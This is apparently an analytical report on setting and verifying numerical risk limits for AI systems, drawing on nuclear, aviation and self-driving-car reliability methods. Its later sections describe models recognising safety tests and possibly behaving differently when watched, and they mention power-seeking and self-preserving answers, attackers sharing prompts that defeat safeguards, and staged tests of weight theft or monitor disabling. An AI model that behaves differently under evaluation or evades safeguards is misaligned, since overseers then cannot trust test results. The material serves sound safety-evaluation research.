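The middle column is for functions that act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the right-hand column is for those that act more often or continuously. The two columns roughly agree at one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a function that fails on one in 10,000 yearly demands fails about once in 88 million hours, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour.

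Engineers choose a level by working out how much the function must reduce a risk. If a vessel would burst once every ten years without protection, and the owner will accept one burst in 20,000 years, the protection may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which requires level 3.

Confusing the two measures can make an AI safeguard look much better than it is. A filter that misses one harmful request in 10,000 would be on the boundary between levels 3 and 4 if it received one harmful request a year, but if it received 10,000, it would fail about once a year. A target expressed as a failure rate per demand therefore also has to state the number of demands. For an AI agent that runs a chemical plant continuously, an hourly limit makes more sense.

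### Dividing the total among causes

The probability that at least one of several causes leads to failure is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

P(failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This holds whether or not the causes are related, which makes addition the safe way to divide a limit. An AI developer with a yearly limit of 0.1%, including the reserve for unlisted threats suggested earlier, might divide it like this:

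| Cause | Share of the yearly limit |
|---|---|
| Misuse by users who ask openly | 0.020% |
| Attacks that defeat the safeguards | 0.020% |
| Theft of the weights | 0.015% |
| Misaligned behaviour | 0.010% |
| Random errors and failed safeguards | 0.005% |
| Unlisted threats | 0.030% |
| **Total** | **0.100%** |

If the causes were independent, the exact total would be 0.09996%, so adding their probabilities introduces very little error. The sum is a poor estimate only when the probabilities are large. Two independent causes with a 60% chance each add up to 120%, but the chance of at least one is 84%. The drafter also needs a rule for events that fit two rows. If a thief steals the weights and then uses them to attack a bank, the drafter could count the attack under theft.

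Equal shares are simple but wasteful. Suppose the developer must spend $30 million to cut the risk from theft by 0.01 percentage points, but only $5 million to cut the risk from open misuse by the same amount. It can meet the same total for $25 million less by raising theft's share by 0.01 points and lowering misuse's share to match. An assessor should be suspicious, though, if the largest share goes to the cause that is hardest to measure.

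US rules for rocket launches show why the total risk should matter more than how it is divided among causes. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators used to limit the risk from each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million, but later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the other hazards would have failed the old rule, even though its total of 80 in a million is below the 90 in a million that the three old limits allowed together.

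If a target limits each cause to 0.02% but sets no limit on the total, a developer can triple the risk allowed from one cause by relabelling it as three. Aviation's limit for each catastrophic failure condition has the same weakness, since an aircraft with 1,000 such conditions could have ten times the total risk of one with 100.

### When probabilities can be multiplied

Addition applies when any one cause is enough for failure. If a failure requires several things to go wrong together, its probability is smaller:

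P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(B given A) equals P(B) only if A and B are independent, and only then can the analyst multiply the two separate figures. Software engineers once hoped to reach very low failure rates by having separate teams write three versions of a program, running them together and combining their outputs by vote. If each version failed once in 1,000 uses and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion. Rushby reports that experiments and theory both showed that related failures cannot be ignored. Engineers have largely abandoned the idea, in part because measuring how often the versions fail together is as hard as measuring the very low rate they wanted.

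Let c be the probability that a shared cause, such as an error in the instructions given to all three teams, makes every version fail. Let q be the probability that a version fails independently of the others. The chance that all three fail is approximately c + q³. In the table, each version's total failure probability stays at one in 1,000, while the share from the shared cause varies.

| Share of failures from a common cause | Chance that all three versions fail |
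|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |

If 1% of failures have a shared cause, the combined system is 10,000 times more likely to fail than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest. Adding a fourth version would barely help, because the shared cause would make it fail too.

People can make the same mistake with AI safeguards. Suppose a model's training to refuse, a filter on requests and a filter on answers each miss one harmful request in 100. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that one in a million will get past all three. But if one harmful request in 1,000 uses a disguise that works against all three, at least one in 1,000 will get through. Attackers will look for such disguises and share them, so the proportion is likely to rise.

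The attacker's skill can also be a shared cause. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a skilled tenth of attackers have a 90% chance of completing each one, while the rest have a 20% chance. The average chance at each stage is 27%, and multiplying the five averages gives 0.14%. The true average chance of completing all five stages is about 5.9%, roughly 40 times higher, because each stage stops most of the less skilled attackers, so those who reach the later stages are mostly skilled and likely to complete them.

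Anterola and colleagues model cyberattacks by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. This is correct as long as each probability is the chance of success among attackers who have completed the earlier stages. They acknowledge that their figures neglect correlation between stages and do not vary with the type of attacker. Using averages for all attackers in such a model could badly underestimate the risk.

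### Numbers proposed for AI

Few people have proposed an explicit limit for AI. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

Russell's starting point is much stricter than American regulation, which allows core damage 1,000 times as often and a large release ten times as often. Applied to the US limit for core damage, the same reasoning would permit an extinction risk between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year. But Russell makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, which is a small adjustment for the loss of everyone. The individual limit of one in a million a year is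 a firmer ceiling because it doesn't depend on the starting point or the size of the adjustment. Russell's range is 100 to 1,000 times below it.

Russell also says that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a yearly extinction risk of about 0.1%. The same article gives estimates by technology executives of the chance that AI will cause catastrophic harm to humanity: 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. These are not yearly figures, so they cannot be compared directly with his limit.

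The cap on loss of control that Gan analysed, 11% a year, is more than ten million times Russell's higher figure. Only part of that gap is explained by the fact that losing control need not lead to extinction. Even if just one loss of control in 1,000 led to extinction, the cap would permit a yearly extinction risk of about one in 9,000. A cap that loose makes sense only as a first restraint on companies that might otherwise run even larger risks.

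Anterola and colleagues instead propose a method for setting common minimum standards. They describe their cyber figures as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. For AI that automates AI research, they base the threshold on whether progress speeds up, since they could not tie it to a particular route to harm.

Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Other campaigners prefer "red lines", which forbid certain capabilities or behaviour outright. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. No test can establish that the probability of a breach is zero, so an inspector enforcing a red line, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, still has to decide how small a probability to accept.

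### The case for and against numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues made the first full case for AI risk thresholds in 2024. A risk threshold addresses the harm the public cares about, whereas a capability threshold may restrict a harmless model. Risk thresholds can also use the same units for cyberattacks and pandemics, so a developer can compare the two and spend its safety budget consistently. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an unwelcome estimate, that the risk is acceptable. Regulators can also let developers find cheaper ways to meet the limit.

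They considered several objections besides the difficulty of estimating risk. A developer cannot be responsible for all the countless effects of a general-purpose technology, so the regulator has to say which ones count. Choosing the probability also means deciding how much to value a human life or the interests of future generations. People will disagree about this, but a company that releases a model without a stated limit has made the same decision implicitly.

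The temptation to produce low estimates is harder to remove, because uncertain evidence lets a company arrive at 0.09% when the limit is 0.1%. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or make their own, and that companies involve outside assessors. Companies could also ask different people to estimate each stage of an attack, so that no single assessor determines the overall estimate. This helps only if each assessor considers attackers who have completed the earlier stages, as explained above. Requiring a confidence level would also help, because a developer with little evidence could not pass just by giving a low best guess. Capability thresholds also create the incentive to underestimate, since a company can test a model half-heartedly and report that it falls below the threshold.

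*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about many of these questions in late 2024. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
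| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a system | 1.22 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, affected people and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be at least partly quantitative | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

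The experts mildly favoured basing risk thresholds on expert opinion, other industries' limits or cost-benefit analysis, and rated the three almost equally. They were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday life. The survey did not ask whether thresholds were the right tool, so it is better evidence of who these experts think should choose a limit than of whether limits are a good idea. Schuett had also co-written the 2024 proposal.

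The neutral rating for automatic blocking fits Koessler and colleagues' view that a risk estimate should inform a decision but not determine it. They suggest that exceeding the limit could require a company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator with the power to stop the release. The regulator's veto is the strongest of these safeguards, because a board that answers to shareholders may be tempted to approve the release anyway.

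Khlaaf and Myers West object that governments have failed to decide what risk from AI is acceptable, so AI companies and AI safety organisations have decided for them. They argue that these groups have used a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify weaker standards than those for nuclear power and other safety-critical systems. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. They also reject average human performance as the standard for AI, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do.

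Their argument is strongest where AI takes over a job that already has a limit. If flight-control software must meet 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour, replacing it with a language model is no reason to accept more crashes. The argument is less helpful for a chatbot that might assist a terrorist, because older industries have no equivalent limit to borrow. Russell's proposal shows that concern about extinction can lead to a stricter limit as well as a weaker one.

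Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to demonstrate that they meet it. AI developers, by contrast, mostly governed themselves. A regulator could adopt the older arrangement for AI without understanding every safeguard. It could set the total acceptable risk after consulting the kind of panel that the surveyed experts favoured, and let each developer propose how to divide it. An independent assessor would then check the division, especially wherever the developer had multiplied probabilities.

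## How much testing a target requires

The most direct way to check a target is to run the system many times and count the failures. A very safe system should produce none, so the assessor has to work out how much a test with no failures proves.

### The zero-failure rule

As with repeated uses, a system that fails each test independently with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n tests in a row. To reach a confidence of C, the tester needs enough tests that a system exactly at the limit would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − C:

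(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of p = 0.001 and 95% confidence, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 clean tests. At 99% confidence, the tester needs 4,603. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the tester needs about 3/p clean tests at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%.

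For a system that runs continuously, exp(−λt) replaces (1 − p)ⁿ, and the same steps give t ≥ −ln(1 − C)/λ, or about 3/λ at 95% confidence. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates both versions for the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508.

| Limit to establish | Clean record for 95% confidence | Clean record for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
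| 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁷ failures per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,300 years) |
| 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | 300 million hours (34,000 years) | 460 million hours (53,000 years) |

Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, tests would show this few failures at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the target, which also depends on how plausible that was before the tests.

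By this rule, verifying the earlier example of a complete AI target, a limit of 0.1% over 12 months at 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 years of operation without the failure event. Running more copies does not shorten this, because the limit covers all the copies together. In general, to show a 99.9% chance of getting through some amount of use without a failure, a developer needs about 3,000 times that much failure-free use at the same confidence.

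With a limit of 0.001, the tester needs about 4,740 tests if one of them fails, 58% more than if none do. But the tester must decide before testing starts how many failures to allow. Someone who plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 4,742 has given the system two chances to pass. A system exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developer instead repairs the fault, the count normally starts again, because the earlier tests were run on a different system.

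The rule also rejects many systems that meet the limit. A system ten times safer than the limit still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests. To have a 95% chance of no failures, a system would have to be about 58 times safer than the limit.

### The limits found in 1993

Two papers from 1993 applied this arithmetic to aircraft software, where the limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With ten units running together, the first failure would take an average of 114,000 years, and with 10,000 units it would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that cost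 would rarely allow more than ten units.

Testing can be much faster than real use for a system that rarely receives inputs. If a system receives one input a month but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would cover as many inputs as more than a million years of use. This might apply to an AI system's emergency shutdown, but it doesn't apply to a flight-control computer, which already handles ten or more inputs a second. Someone also has to decide whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

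Engineers had hoped to shorten testing with "reliability growth models", which project how much more reliable a program will become as bugs are fixed. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six programs. In one, the chance of failure fell from 98% per input to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. On that trend, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the time needed to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

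Testing has diminishing returns because bugs that cause frequent failures appear first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data from a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

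Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with little prior knowledge should conclude from a clean record. Suppose that before testing, the observer considers every failure rate λ equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, turns this into the distribution t₀ exp(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that distribution gives

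P(survive t more hours) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−λt) t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and a 95% chance of lasting another 53. Likewise, an AI system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting a second year. For a 99.9% chance of lasting one more year, it would need to have already run for 999 years without failing.

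Littlewood and Strigini admit that an observer who considers every failure rate equally likely is unrealistic, so they tried stronger starting beliefs. In their example, an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. That observer must already have believed before the tests that the chance was about 46%, so the tests raised it by only about four percentage points.

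Airliners are far safer than testing could have shown. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, considers what would happen if every critical system on every airliner failed catastrophically at a rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour, which is often said to be about the lowest rate testing can establish. With 100 such systems on each aircraft and 50 million flight-hours a year, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number was around 40 airliner accidents from all causes, but engineers could only learn this after the aircraft had flown.

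In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged the basic message of their earlier paper still valid, although the details had changed. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the weak points were now the fidelity of the simulation and the trustworthiness of the "oracle" that decides whether an output is correct. They would also have put more weight on confidence. They explained that their original claim was only that each kind of evidence can support claims up to some limit, and that this limit differs between a few lines of code in a nuclear plant and a national air traffic system. They rejected the common reading that no one can ever establish a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

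Reliability requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while the one proposed for a newer reactor design needed 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini saw no matching progress in the ability to check whether a system met such requirements.

### Starting from what the assessor knows

Most assessors know something about how engineers built the system and how similar systems have performed. Ordinary Bayesian inference can use that knowledge, but it requires a complete probability distribution over failure rates. Nobody can justify a distribution in that much detail, and when tests produce few or no failures, the details assessors can't justify can determine the result.

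Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior distribution. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), the assessor states three numbers before the road tests: an engineering goal ε for the failure rate, the probability θ that the car already meets that goal, and the lowest failure rate that current technology could achieve. Many prior distributions fit these numbers, and the method uses the one that would leave the assessor least confident in the car's safety after the tests.

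Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst distribution has only two possible failure rates. If the tests produce no failures, one of them is exactly ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal, and it has probability θ. The other is just above the limit p that the assessor wants to establish, with probability 1 − θ. A car that barely misses the limit is the unsafe car most likely to pass the tests, so it is the hardest to rule out. After n clean miles, the odds that the car meets the limit are

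θ / (1 − θ) × exp((p − ε)n)

In their example, human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe. The company aimed to make the car 100 times safer than human drivers, and before testing, the assessor is 90% sure that it succeeded. The odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so the tests have to multiply them by 2.11. That takes 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the zero-failure rule.

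| Confidence before the tests that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The 10% and 90% figures are from Zhao and colleagues, and the others follow from the formula. An assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no road tests. The reduction in testing comes entirely from the earlier evidence, so an outsider has to examine that evidence as closely as the mileage. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety system that can stop the car and does not use machine learning, because engineers know how to verify such a system. They say that how to justify strong enough prior beliefs for cars is still an unsolved problem. Justifying them is even harder for a language model, because its safeguards are often machine-learning systems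 themselves.

Under this method, a single death greatly increases the testing required. For a somewhat stricter limit, 4.12 deaths per billion miles, an assessor who starts at 90% confidence would need about 190 million miles without a death. If one person dies, the requirement rises to 3.9 billion miles. This is because the worst distribution after a death is one in which a car that meets its goal is almost perfect. A death would be nearly impossible with such a car, so it is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet its goal.

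The worst-case distribution also depends on which measure is being calculated. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an assessor who finds the worst case for one measure and uses it to calculate another will always err towards optimism. For a target with a horizon, the relevant measure is the probability of no failures over a future period. Salako (2025) derives the worst case for that measure directly in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

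### What driverless miles can settle

The figure of 275 million miles comes from a 2016 calculation by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation. A fleet of 100 self-driving cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If some deaths occurred during testing, the fleet would need to drive about 5 billion miles, which would take 227 years, to show that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers.

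Less severe events are much easier to measure because they happen more often. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and records half as many events as human drivers would have caused over that distance. The table shows how often a fleet no safer than human drivers would do at least that well by luck. The death rate is the actual US rate, and the other two are illustrative.

| Event | Number expected from human drivers | Chance that an equally dangerous car records half as many or fewer |
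|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.1 | 34% |
| Serious injury, if ten times as common | 11 | 4% |
| Any crash, if 100 times as common | 109 | Less than 1 in 10 million |

This mileage would be enough to show whether the cars crash less often than human drivers. It would also provide fair evidence about serious injuries, but little about deaths. Fewer crashes probably mean fewer deaths, but a car that avoids thousands of small collisions could still have a rare fault that causes fatal crashes at high speed. The comparison also assumes that the human drivers used similar roads in similar weather.

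The most frequent events can be both counted and forecast. Companies testing self-driving cars on public roads in California had to report each "disengagement", in which a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues fitted eight growth models to 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's tests. Most of the models consistently overestimated or underestimated the distance to the next disengagement. After correcting the models for their past errors, the researchers estimated that Waymo's cars had an even chance of going 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next one.

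Zhao and colleagues caution that disengagements are a poor measure of safety, and that rewarding a low count encourages companies to reduce the count instead of the danger. A growth model would also not detect a disastrous software update until the next failure. The same cautions apply to AI developers' counts of minor failures, such as users getting past a filter.

A company can gather evidence on the road without exposing many people to risk at once. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with limited use and expands as miles without failures raise the conservative estimate of safety. Early passengers still travel before anyone has established an upper limit on their risk.

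### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Testing a language model is much faster than test-driving a car, but the model also gets far more use. Companies' models handle billions of requests a day, while a typical safety test has hundreds or thousands. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to make up for this difference by getting more information from each test.

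A model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses today might succeed on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate each test request's chance of success, which they call its elicitation probability. They then look at how the largest of these probabilities, p, grows as the number of requests increases. Statistical theory suggests that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p by about the same factor. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten test requests with the highest elicitation probabilities and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

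Suppose 1 in 100 requests has an elicitation probability p of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 10,000. From the first threshold to the second, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2.

| Share of requests at least this dangerous | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
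| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Small errors in the measurements produce much larger errors in the forecast. If the second measurement had been 0.001%, the forecast for one request in 100,000 would have been about 0.03%, roughly 50 times lower.

The main experiment used automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method that extrapolated from typical requests had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

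A second experiment varied the instructions that businesses give a model when they adapt it for uses such as sales or medicine. It measured how likely the model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under each instruction. When no instruction in the test had made such an answer the likelier choice, forecasts of the highest probability in the larger set of instructions were off by 14 percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues note that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in more open-ended settings.

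They tested forecasts reaching at most three powers of ten beyond the sample size, but a developer with 1,000 tests and a billion daily users would need a forecast reaching six. They also assumed that future requests resemble the test requests and that attackers do not adapt.

Later methods find rare outputs with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses an altered, less safe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often. It then weights each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a harmful-answer probability of about one in 10,000 for a given request. Ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of producing a single harmful answer in 500 samples.

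*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. Each stage keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme responses and generates similar prompts for the next. If a tenth of prompts pass the first stage, a tenth of the next set pass the second, and a fifth of the third set cross the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but it was measuring excessively long or repetitive answers, which a computer can score easily. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, so Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

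All three methods estimate the chance of an output, but the target limits the chance of a disaster, so a developer also has to estimate how often a harmful answer leads to an attack and how often such attacks succeed.

### When tests stop resembling use

Every calculation above assumes that the test cases are representative of real use. Ladkin adds that the testers must detect every failure and that earlier runs must not affect later ones. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software rarely meets such conditions. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs perfectly for 35,040 hours, then fails on 29 February 2020. They also object to treating a million copies running for an hour as equal to one copy running for a million hours. An AI agent that behaves well for an hour may behave badly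 after a month of accumulating notes and instructions.

Daniels and Tudor conclude that many software reliability models do not deserve confidence. Their examples support the narrower conclusion that a record without failures is evidence only about the conditions that occurred in it. Testers can include a condition they know about, such as a leap day, but three of the most important differences between testing and using an AI system are hard to remove.

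**Adaptive attackers.** Tests that imitate ordinary users reveal little about how often a model will fail against attackers, who search for failures and share them. Even if only one random prompt in a million defeats a model's safeguards, once an attacker publishes that prompt, the safeguards will fail almost every time someone copies it.

Testers can hire skilled attackers instead of using random prompts, but then each team counts as one test. The earlier example allowed a team working for a month a one-in-1,000 chance of success. By the zero-failure rule, 2,995 teams would have to try without any succeeding. If a developer hires 30 teams and none succeeds, it can claim with 95% confidence only that a similar team's chance of success is below about 10%. Automated searches for harmful prompts are cheaper, but as Eshra and colleagues point out, they find failures without showing how probable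 they are.

**Correlated prompts.** Test writers often produce thousands of prompts by varying a few templates. If 3,000 prompts come from 30 templates, and a model that handles one version of a template handles them all, the tester has only 30 independent tests, and the limit is again about 10% instead of 0.1%. Even mild correlation raises the limit. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 100 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the limit is about 1.1%.

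*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may be correlated. The assessor must also state how likely it is that one failure makes the next more or less probable.

Grading mistakes can be correlated too. If an automated grader misses half of all harmful answers at random, the tester needs twice as many clean tests. If it misses every harmful answer of one kind, such as those in a language it handles poorly, no number of tests will reveal them.

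**Models that recognise tests.** A language model, unlike a car, might behave more carefully when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The researchers chose the questions that worked best for each model, because questions that worked well for one model could leave another performing near chance.

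Each model's score was the share of pairs, each made up of one test and one real conversation, in which it rated the test as more test-like. Guessing would give 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest, so later models may well score higher still. The measurement is imperfect, since about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations depended on which company's model had written the replies.

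Li and colleagues measured how well models recognise a test when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The usual evidence for that is the reasoning a model writes before it replies. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of the records from one alignment evaluation. Li and colleagues report that the figure for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are lower limits, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

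Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the experiments. In some, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. In another, on models with published weights, the same kind of change had at most a small effect on the answers. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, if it misbehaves because it believes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

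A cautious assumption is that a test provides no evidence if the model recognises it as a test. If a model recognises 9% of 3,000 clean tests, 2,730 remain and the supported limit rises only from 0.1% to 0.11%. If it recognises 80%, 600 remain and the limit is 0.5%. These limits assume that the remaining tests are representative, which is doubtful because a staged chance to steal weights or disable a monitor may be easier to recognise than a routine request. If the model recognises every such staged test, the clean record gives no information about the behaviour that matters most, and repeating the tests would not help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

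## Supporting a target that testing cannot reach

When demonstrating a target by testing would require more failure-free use than anyone can collect, a developer has to support the target with other evidence. The developer can model how harm would happen, argue that the system is safe, ask experts, or try to prove that certain failures cannot occur. All of these methods depend on assumptions, and doubt about those assumptions often adds more to the final risk estimate than the failure probability the developer has calculated.

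### Building an estimate from parts

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into two tasks. Scenario building traces the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation assigns them a likelihood and a severity. A model's score on a hacking test is only one input to this process.

Jackson and colleagues trace the method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from a fault and branches on whether each safety system works. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once every 100 years, the backup cooling then fails 1% of the time, and the containment building then fails 10% of the time. A release would happen once in 100,000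 years. Engineers cannot wait long enough to measure that rate directly, but they can test the backup pumps to estimate how often the backup cooling fails.

Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from attacks that use AI by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. Their cyber model starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide that total among ten kinds of attack, then estimate how much the harm would grow if the public had online access to an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

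One estimate of ransomware harm to large companies assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which gives $100 billion a year. It also assumes that AI adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of the new ones succeed. The added harm is then 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | New attempts with AI | Success rate of new attempts | Harm added |
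|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | $80 billion | 16 million | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Impersonation fraud against businesses | $85 billion | 300,000 | 20% | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | $100 billion | 5,000 | 60% | $12.0 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller companies | $55 billion | 50,000 | 30% | $8.3 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | 3 million | 12% | $7.2 billion |
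| Data theft from large companies | $50 billion | 2,500 | 60% | $6.0 billion |
| The four most sophisticated kinds | $90 billion | About 160 | 1% or less | $0.2 billion |
| **Total** | **$500 billion** | | | **$67.9 billion** |

Anterola and colleagues call these parameters their own illustrative estimates, and chose the baseline values so that the ten kinds of attack would total $500 billion. The calculation also counts only new attempts. If existing attackers used the model too, and matched the newcomers' success rates in the first six rows, they would add another $96.5 billion.

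The 60% success rate comes from a simulated attack on a company network. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on the attack ten times, and it completed all 32 steps in six of those tries. With so few tries, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the rate by multiplying the chances of success at eight stages of an attack, and got 8.4%. They do not resolve this sevenfold difference. Using the lower figure would reduce the total only to about $52 billion, because nearly three-quarters of it comes from phishing, fraud and other common attacks.

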